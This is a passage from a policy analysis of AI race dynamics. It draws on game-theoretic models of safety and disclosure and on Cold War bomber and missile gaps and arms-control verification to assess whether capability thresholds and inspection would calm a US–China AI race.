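The loser's carelessness may also be dangerous, for instance if both states test risky systems along the way. Each state then takes on the full disadvantage of its own caution but controls only part of the danger, so both become less careful. When neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is at its maximum and the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, the safety level is half what it would be if only the winner's counted, unless that level would already be at its upper limit. This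 version probably describes AI better than the basic one, because a dangerous system is still dangerous if a laggard builds it six months late.

### How decisive is a race to advanced AI?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It raised spending on the Manhattan Project to 0.4 percent of national income in 1944, and it went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The pattern fits the model, but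 the war would have brought more secrecy, money and haste even if the science had stayed uncertain.

They also match a historical case to each combination of information and gap:

- **Public information, small gap:** The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States, which had given its satellite programme little priority, launched its own four months later.
- **Public information, large gap:** Most states without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not try to catch up.
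- **Private information, large gap:** The United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles and built them in a hurry.
- **Private information, small gap:** South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

The history includes only one case for each combination, so it illustrates the model without testing it. Some of the cases also fit the model loosely. Satellites posed little danger to anyone, so Sputnik is an example of a state hurrying but not of two states risking a shared disaster. Countries that stayed out of the nuclear race had other reasons to do so, since they were offered civilian nuclear technology and risked retaliation if they built a bomb.

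For AI, the evidence on decisiveness is mixed. American companies have kept a lead of several months for years without settling the competition between the two countries, which suggests a low value of m. But m would be high if small leads compound, as they could once AI does most AI research. What governments believe about m matters more here than its true value. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous. Their example was the excitement about language models, at a time when many experts thought AI that could do every human job was decades away. Language models have since improved so fast that a government could reasonably believe the race has become decisive.

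### A threshold that makes parity visible

An agreed threshold would reveal less than full disclosure because it shows only which side of a line each state is on. Neither paper models this, but the two-team example can be extended to cover it. Suppose again that capabilities range from 0 to 2, enmity is at its maximum, the better performer always wins and each state knows its own capability. An inspectorate now announces whether each state is above or below 1.

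If the inspectorate announces that both states are above the line, each learns that its rival's capability is between 1 and 2. Before the announcement, a state with a capability of 1.8 thought its rival was probably much weaker and chose a safety level of 0.9. Now that it has to beat a stronger rival, it lowers its safety level to 0.4, half its distance above the line. Across all pairs of states above the line, the average risk rises from 17 percent to 67 percent. If the inspectorate announces that both are below the line, nothing changes, because neither had been counting on facing a weaker rival.

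This is an extreme case. In a race with m = 2, level states would stay fully safe, and learning that both had crossed the line would do little harm. But the example shows a weakness in treating visible parity as a goal in itself, because news that the two states are level alarms one that thought it had time to be careful, even though it reassures one that feared being far behind.

The states in these models can choose any safety level once they know each other's capability. A threshold could remove that choice by requiring every state that crosses it to adopt the same verified safeguards. If the states are equally capable, this would not change either one's chance of winning, because only the difference in their performance affects the result. At m = 10, a minimum safety level of 0.8 would reduce the risk from 80 percent to 20 percent and leave each state's chance of winning at one half.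 Visible parity is therefore most dangerous when a threshold reveals capability without requiring safeguards. A shared safeguard would be harder to agree on when one state is far ahead, because the state behind would give up its best chance of catching up.

### Rivals that can respond to each other

States in these models choose their safety level only once, so a state that sees its rival cut corners cannot respond. In a repeated game like the one in the previous section, a state can also use what it learns about its rival to decide how to respond.

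*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither will go beyond a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because a lead would no longer be worth the risk.

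Rivalry still affects how far firms advance before they stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the risk of disaster grows as the technology advances. If the firms split the market equally whatever they build, they stop at a technology level of about 1.0. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, the limit rises to about 3.5 under the example's settings. Perfect visibility limits the extra danger that competition creates but does not remove it.

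That limit can disappear when monitoring is slow. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and remains exposed to the risks the rival is taking. If the average delay in noticing is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Both firms always stop eventually if monitoring is fast enough, but each would prefer to stop second.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens if each firm suspects that its rival is a type that never stops. Both always race to disaster when trust is very low and almost never do when it is high. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing for ever are both possible, and better monitoring can backfire. With faster detection, a firm loses less by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, but if both wait for that confirmation, neither stops. Improving detection can eliminate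 the equilibrium in which both stop early, although fast enough detection can restore it. A modest improvement in monitoring between two suspicious governments might therefore be worse than none.

In one equilibrium of their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research, and the follower races until it catches up. Once they are level, both advance no faster than safety research does. Joint restraint therefore starts at parity, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners in a decisive race is greatest there.

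The models differ because each firm in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* knows that if it speeds up, the other will stop holding back. But if the technology is already far ahead of safety research, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing. Faster safety research and greater patience make restraint easier to sustain.

Whether visible parity calms or intensifies an AI race may therefore depend on timing. Two states that reach parity years before the technology could be decisive have time to observe and respond to each other, but if they reach it in what both think are the last few months before that point, they are closer to the single choice that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could give rivals more time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, as an example.

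### When a laboratory chooses what to reveal

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. The announcement warned defenders, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model with this capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme, running since February, that gave cyber defenders access to its models.

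*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this episode to introduce a model in which a laboratory decides whether to reveal a danger. Ding contrasts this with models that treat what rivals can see as fixed, and places in that group the models of Emery-Xu and colleagues, of Fudenberg and Koh, and of Biais, Landier and Vives in *The Simple Game Theory of AI Race* (2026). Public records cannot show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Evidence of a competitive response is clearer in mathematics, where OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

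The model has two laboratories. One finds verifiable evidence that its system is dangerous and can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning helps defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt both laboratories. Advanced projects produce such evidence more often, so the rival can infer from a warning that the sender is more likely to be advanced, even though the warning contains nothing about the sender's progress.

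In Ding's numerical example, a rival that speeds up gains 10 if the sender is advanced and nothing if it is not. It also loses 3, or 6 if the danger is real. After a warning, the rival should therefore speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that the sender is advanced. Since 70 percent of laboratories with evidence of danger are advanced, the rival would speed up every time if they all published.

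But laboratories can keep quiet, and advanced ones have more reason to, because a rival's acceleration lowers their payoff by 3, compared with 1 for less advanced laboratories. If publishing a warning is worth 4 to the sender, before subtracting the effort of preparing it, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with evidence publish it, compared with 28 percent of less advanced ones with evidence. This difference lowers the share of advanced laboratories among those that issue warnings to exactly 60 percent, at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. If it did so more often, more advanced laboratories would stay silent, and speeding up would no longer benefit the rival.

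A subsidy for warnings therefore has mixed results. It brings out more reports, but the rival also speeds up after a larger share of them. An observer who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of laboratories, and could easily miss that the race had intensified. The example starts from an accident risk of 3.6 percent, and all the changes are small:

| Subsidy per warning | Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
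|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely if there is no subsidy. A laboratory pays for its own warning and shares in the damage from an accident, so it warns only if the help to defenders outweighs the danger of speeding up a rival. A subsidy removes that guarantee, because a laboratory may then publish a warning for the money.

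Ding also adds a confidential channel that the rival cannot see but that reaches fewer defenders. With a subsidy of 3.25, about a third of the advanced laboratories that report use this channel. The rival now speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. Advanced laboratories that can report confidentially keep issuing public warnings only if the rival seldom speeds up in response.

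If a threshold required laboratories to publish, they could no longer choose to stay silent. In Ding's example, the rival would see a random sample of dangerous systems, 70 percent of them from advanced laboratories, and would speed up after every report. Using the same numbers, accident risk would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If the compulsory reports went only to defenders and helped them just as much, the risk would fall by 0.6 points. An AI threshold may therefore be safer if crossing it triggers a confidential report instead of a public announcement, at least where the main purpose is to fix a specific danger.

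Ding models laboratories, so the result may not apply to states. A government that finds its AI can break into foreign computers might want to keep the vulnerabilities for its own use, and a warning would help its rival's defenders as well as its own. Confidentiality also defeats the purpose if the aim is to show a rival government how advanced the other is. Even for laboratories, the result holds only if the rival can still catch up. If the leading laboratory were too far ahead, news of its progress would discourage the rival, giving advanced laboratories a reason to disclose it.

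### What the models leave out

None of these models lets a state attack its rival. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that learns it is far behind in a decisive race mostly accepts losing, because its only option is to cut corners and that no longer helps much. A real government might attack while it still could, so a threshold might be most dangerous when it reveals a wide gap, which is when the race is safest in the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that states may attack to prevent a shift in power, but set that danger aside to study accidents.

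Even without an attack, people who are losing may not behave as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to what the opponent does. This is weak evidence about states, because the analyses were not planned in advance and the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it. But it casts doubt on the idea that a laggard will relax once it sees how far behind it is.

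Information also arrives from outside in every model except Ding's, and in all of them what a rival reveals is true. In practice, states can bluff, as Soviet leaders did about their missiles in the 1950s. States also spy, which can change the race as well as reveal how it stands. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that espionage brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Inspectors who measure a rival's AI could likewise learn how to build it, so inspection might shrink the capability gap. The model rules this out by treating each state's capability as fixed, which also excludes bargains in which a leader shares technology in return for restraint.

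The models also assume that rivals agree on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state may cut corners only because it thinks its rival believes small leads matter. Two governments could then race dangerously over a lead that neither thinks is important, and publishing their capabilities would not correct their mistaken beliefs about each other.

Most of the models have two players and treat each as a single decision-maker. Armstrong and colleagues find that additional teams can increase the danger, and both the United States and China have several leading laboratories that compete with each other. Roussel and colleagues add that leaders also face domestic contests, such as the four-year American election cycle, which can reward decisions that make little long-term sense for the country. They also note that a race may continue after someone wins it, since the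 loser can still build its own system. The threshold would then have to restrain the laggard as well as the leader, even after both states had seen the leader cross it and the laggard had the most reason to hurry.

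## What the Cold War shows about transparency between nuclear rivals

In most of the models described so far, states learn only true things about each other and cannot attack. In the Cold War, Soviet leaders bluffed about their forces, American leaders based their plans on the bluff, and each side could have struck the other. The United States badly overestimated Soviet nuclear forces twice, first bombers and then missiles, and both times learned the truth within a few years. Its response each time is a rough test of the claim that visibility calms a race.

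### The bomber gap

At a 1955 flypast, the Soviet air force flew ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand, then apparently flew the same ten past again in a different formation. American observers thought they had seen at least 20 aircraft. Since some of any fleet is always under repair, they assumed there could be 40 in all. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an introduction to a collection of declassified estimates, the ten were probably the only Bisons in existence.

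In March 1956, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated in the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956) that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear heavy bombers. They expected it to have about 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The analysts admitted that they had too little intelligence to judge the planned size of the force with any confidence. They relied partly on what they thought Soviet leaders would decide they needed. In the end, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

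The first correction came from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. In June and July 1956, U-2s photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers at any of them, according to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War*. The US Air Force had claimed there were almost 100. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* credits the photographs with settling the argument.

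They settled how many bombers the Soviet Union had, but not how many it would build. The 1957 estimate still forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960. The figure dropped to between 100 and 200 only in the 1958 estimate, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a White House comparison by the president's son. By then analysts had concluded that Soviet leaders had given up on a rapid build-up. Meanwhile Congress had voted more money for bombers than the president wanted, and the United States went on to build 744 B-52s.

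### The missile gap

The second scare began in August 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and grew with the launch of Sputnik that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. American analysts accepted this as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a declassified CIA history. Their table compares the forecasts that the agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

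| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | US Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Analysts could detect missile tests and assumed the Soviet Union would deploy what it was testing. But Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few of these missiles and wait for a better one. The missiles were cumbersome and used a fuel that could not stay in the tank for long.

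By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range itself. Most agencies lowered their forecasts in response, but the Air Force took the result as a sign that the others were missing something and raised its own. The estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes, and its forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 missiles (the Army and Navy) to 700 (the Air Force). Parkinson and Potter remark that the footnotes served each service's short-term interests. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions, were more accurate about Soviet ICBMs.

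The search for better information was dangerous. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. Satellites took over within months, and in August 1960 the United States recovered the first usable satellite film of the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev cared more about seeming to have a large missile force than about having one.

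*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (21 September 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian) lowered the American intelligence agencies' estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Air Force put it at about 50. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. Satellites let analysts see construction under way, and they knew roughly how long a site took to finish, so they could forecast a year or two ahead. They still could not see Soviet plans. Later in the 1960s, American estimates erred in the other direction and forecast too few Soviet missiles.

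### What each side did once the truth was out

The American build-up did not slow sharply after September 1961, which suggests that worst-case planning was not its only cause. President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, had already expanded the missile programmes that spring. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. Better information may have limited the build-up, since Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, held Minuteman, the main land-based missile, to 1,000, well below what the Air Force had asked for. But McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more accurately what the Soviets planned.

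The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* concludes that the photographs allowed policymakers to "shift gears", but they did so only after the money and factories had been committed. They also had a good reason to keep building, because the Soviet force was growing. A later estimate in the Office of the Historian's collection put it at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. A CIA paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), argues that intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis but that the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight caused it.

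The Soviet Union, whose weakness had been exposed, fared differently. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop published its main finding, and in October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that America was far ahead. After these disclosures, Khrushchev could no longer bluff. The September estimate also counted 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not the United States from Soviet territory. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles of this class to Cuba, within range of American cities. Historians still argue over how much he wanted to close the gap and how much to protect Cuba, but most count the gap among his motives.

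The same intelligence that calmed fears of a Soviet attack also made an American one easier to imagine. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen studied whether a small surprise attack could destroy the Soviet long-range force on the ground. The plan, which Kennedy never adopted, depended on the small number of Soviet targets.

### Why secure retaliation made visibility tolerable

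In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers, all above ground and unprotected, so the main difficulty in destroying them was finding them. American bombers were similarly vulnerable because airfields are large and cannot move. The August 1960 estimate warned that, if the Air Force's forecast was right, Soviet planners would have "high assurance" by mid-1961 of damaging most American bomber bases in a first salvo. A government whose forces are this vulnerable has a reason to launch early.

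Over the following decade both sides put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. This gave each a secure second-strike force, meaning enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Satellites could now show one side the other's missiles without enabling it to destroy them.

Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and both know where every silo is. Each warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. A state that fires its whole force destroys about 600 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has about 400. Attacking first is therefore pointless, even though the attacker knows where every silo is.

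If each missile instead carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at every silo by firing 667 missiles. That leaves the victim with 160 missiles and the attacker with 333. The satellite photographs look the same in both cases, but in the second, striking first gives an advantage. This was the worry about multiple warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, and Good Authority's *As New START expires, what's next?* describes the resulting pressure in a crisis as "use or lose".

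Submarines combined transparency with protection from attack better than silos did. A satellite can count submarines in port and under construction but cannot follow them on patrol, so a rival can know the size of the force without knowing where to aim.

The two governments eventually wrote this logic into their agreements. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration* (2026) points out that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 rested on the principle that neither side should be able to protect itself fully from retaliation. In a 1990 joint statement, the two governments gave priority to "highly survivable systems". Katzke and Futerman treat this statement as the basis for the modern idea of strategic stability.

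Katzke and Futerman worry that superintelligence could remove this foundation by letting its owner find or disable the other side's nuclear forces. If so, an AI threshold would let a state see how close its rival was to making retaliation impossible, while there was still time to attack. This is a weak point in the nuclear analogy, which proponents of MAIM also use. The data centres used to train AI are more like the bomber bases of 1960 than like submarines, because they are few, large and fixed, and nobody has a practical way to hide or harden them. A state could store copies of a trained model elsewhere, but it would still need chips to run them.

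### What the agreed measures revealed

The superpowers reached few agreements on transparency, and most required much less disclosure than was first proposed. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, known as Open Skies, and Khrushchev called it a plot to spy. Moscow had less to gain from the exchange, because much of what Soviet planners wanted to know about American bases was already public. The plan would also have exposed the Soviet deception about its Bison bombers, which it carried out that same year.

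The hotline, agreed in June 1963, was a teletype link that let the American and Soviet leaders explain themselves quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between them had taken hours to arrive. In the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship, not to join the fighting. It was purely a confidence-building measure, which lowered the risk of a misreading but did not reveal or limit either side's forces. A US–China channel for AI incidents would also lower that risk, but it would not reveal or limit either side's AI capabilities.

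The same year showed how hard inspection was. The two governments were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each figure was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty the two governments signed that summer left out underground tests, the one kind that would have needed inspectors.

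By 1972 satellites had made some inspections unnecessary. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers at existing levels. The two states already photographed each other from space, and in both agreements they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide forces from them. Satellite photographs clearly showed silos and submarines under construction, but not how many warheads were inside a missile.

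Mobile missiles were harder to count, because the measures that hide them from attack also hide them from inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how this problem nearly prevented the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. In the first round of talks, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit factories working on stealth aircraft and radar.

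The second round succeeded with a narrower plan. Inspectors would have close access to one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The United States accepted that some cheating might go undetected. Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

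New START, signed in 2010, went furthest in giving each side regular information about the other's current forces. It capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and deployed missiles and bombers at 700, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The warhead limit was about 30 percent lower than in a 2002 treaty, which had added no new verification. The two sides exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved. Inspectors could pick a deployed missile and count its warheads, which no satellite can do. Before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two sides carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to State Department figures in *Fears grow of new nuclear arms race as key U.S.-Russia treaty expires*. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

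### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreed limit on American and Russian strategic weapons has replaced it. Deep Cuts' *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, but without the monitoring. President Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), from the week the treaty lapsed, mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

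Six months later, in August, the newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that no talks were under way and that Washington had not taken up the Russian offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). In November Russia and its allies expressed regret that the old limits had not survived even informally, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START Not Implemented* (2026).

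The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits on its much smaller arsenal. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts that arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), published in December, describes the dialogue as still to come.

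The United States and Russia can still count each other's missile silos by satellite. But they no longer have the warhead counts and notifications that New START provided, and the treaty's promise not to interfere with satellites lapsed with it. Both have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now. In July, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said the United States had confirmed it was ready to use this spare capacity and to convert some bombers back to a nuclear role (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). Russia has an interest in making the accusation, but inspectors can no longer check how many warheads individual missiles carry, so each side has to allow for the possibility that the other has added some.

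### The tradeoff between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman argue that rival states rarely agree not to arm because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Both states should prefer an agreement, since arming against each other often leaves them where they began, only poorer. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they rarely make one, because a state can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors go wherever they like. But a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also shows the inspectors how to attack it.

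In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, which gives a minimum chance of detection, τ. When punishment for cheating means a costly conflict, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side represents the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k, succeeds with probability λ in each period, and gains the cheating state G if it succeeds. The left side represents the deterrent. S is the value that both states save by avoiding conflict, which the monitoring state can offer as a reward and withdraw if it catches the other arming. As before, δ is the weight on the next period.

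A state that can arm faster has to accept closer monitoring. When δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 6 and k = 0.1, monitoring must catch an attempt to arm at least 43 percent of the time if the attempt has a 20 percent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the minimum rises to 78 percent.

Too much monitoring can also rule out an agreement, because inspectors may learn so much that their government would do better to attack, or to build weapons against the weaknesses they have found, than to keep the agreement. If that happens above 60 percent in the example, an agreement is possible in the first case but not the second. Coe and Vaynman find that without such a maximum, some level of monitoring short of perfection would always support an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

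The evidence comes from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals could keep count using spies and newspapers. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and only inspectors could have told which kind they were building.

Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by 2003, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the obstruction involved Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that handled both his weapons secrets and his personal security. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and was supporting his domestic enemies, so full access could have led to his death. American officials were largely unaware of how much this danger mattered to him, and they took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

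Coe and Vaynman compare a failed American proposal of 1964 to freeze missile numbers with the freeze agreed in SALT I in 1972, and credit the difference to better satellites. But the balance of forces had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with a few hundred ICBMs, far behind the United States, whereas by 1972 it had more ICBMs than the United States. Satellites may have been necessary for the agreement, but near parity probably mattered as well.

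The INF case is stronger because the same two governments failed to agree on the same missiles and then reached a deal within a few years. The inspection plan was one of the main things that changed in between, though Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows how common the tradeoff is, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the tradeoff caused.

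A weaker state often has more to fear from inspection than a stronger one. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, and the navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and France would stop relying on the guarantee if it learned how little Britain had to back it. Secrecy let Britain deter Germany and reassure France with forces it did not have. Khrushchev later used secrecy in a similar way to threaten the United States with nonexistent missiles. Inspection can also show an enemy where a state's forces are, and a weak force is easier to destroy once found.

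A government that trails in AI could refuse inspection for the same reasons, and its rival could mistake the refusal for a sign of a secret lead, much as Washington mistook Iraq's resistance to inspection for a sign of hidden weapons.

### Missiles and AI models compared

The Cold War agreements worked best for large objects that took years to build and had few civilian uses. AI models lack almost all the features of missiles that made those agreements possible.

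| Feature | Long-range missiles | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Countability | Satellites can count silos, and inspectors can count warheads | Data centres are visible, but what they have trained is not |
| Copying | Each missile has to be built | A finished model is a file that can be copied |
| Civilian use | Mostly limited to space launch | The same chips and models serve businesses, scientists and armies |
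| Speed of change | Years to design a missile and build its sites | Months between generations of models |
| What inspection gives away | Numbers and locations, with designs mostly hidden | Possibly the methods or the model itself |

A rival can learn most of what it needs to know about a missile arsenal by counting the missiles, since fifty are a larger threat than five. Counting AI models is less useful because fifty may be a smaller threat than a single, more capable one. The closest equivalent to a missile silo is a cluster of thousands of advanced chips, which uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Daley therefore uses as his test case an agreement to declare any training run above a set amount of computing. He calls this a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability, because a state can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

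Inspectors who found a missile over the treaty limit could watch it being destroyed, but an AI model can be copied, and no inspector could be sure of having found every copy. Verification therefore has to work during training. If it detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the result, it provides, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". Theft is also a more direct threat than it was with missiles, because a spy who stole blueprints still needed factories, whereas one who steals a trained model has the finished product, provided there are chips to run it on.

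Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked before under these conditions. Daley instead argues that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector checking a training run could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

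The present evidence favours Daley, since the companies with the strongest models also sell AI to the public. If a government started a crash programme for superintelligence, it might look more like what Katzke and Futerman describe. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe study how civilian use affects arms control in general. Daley takes from their work a contrast between missile silos, which are fixed and distinctive, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. AI lies somewhere between the two, because a data centre is fixed and distinctive like a silo, but the computing inside it can serve civilian or military purposes.

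AI capabilities change faster than missile forces did. In September 1961 American forecasters based their high estimate on the assumption that the Soviet Union could cut the time needed to complete a missile site to about 18 months, so a satellite that passed over every few weeks gave ample notice. On one index Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a follower can reach the leader's current level in less time than it took to finish a missile site. A limit on computing also becomes looser over time, because better training methods allow more capable models within the same limit, whereas a limit of 1,000 missiles means the same thing ten years later. By Coe and Vaynman's formula, faster progress calls for closer monitoring, which exposes more about the state being monitored.

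**What inspection reveals.** Better technology does not automatically ease the tradeoff between checking compliance and protecting secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a tool for checking compliance can also be a tool for espionage. AI is both the thing to be checked and one of the tools. Daley describes a laboratory that hands over only summary records of how it uses its chips. An AI system that combined those records with satellite images, job advertisements and power data might work out when the next model was due. A government that expects this will hand over less, its rival will become more suspicious and ask for more, and better monitoring could leave the two further from an agreement.

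Daley proposes that inspectors use systems that show whether a state is complying and reveal as little else as possible. The inspected state would have a way to check what the systems recorded. The INF factory sensor did something like this for one type of missile. For AI, researchers have demonstrated this approach only on a few narrow tasks, and not against a hostile government.

A Soviet inspector who counted the warheads on an American missile learned nothing about how to build one. An inspection of AI training, however, could help a rival catch up, which gives the leading state a reason to keep inspectors out. The lagging state has the same reason the weaker side had in the Cold War, which is to hide its weakness.

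## The strategists' dispute over sabotage and restraint

A government that cannot inspect a rival's data centres can still spy on them, and may end up sabotaging them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on that possibility. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data. MAIM is probably the most widely discussed proposal for avoiding war on the way to superintelligence. It relies on rivals seeing each other's projects clearly enough to threaten the right ones.

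### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would work

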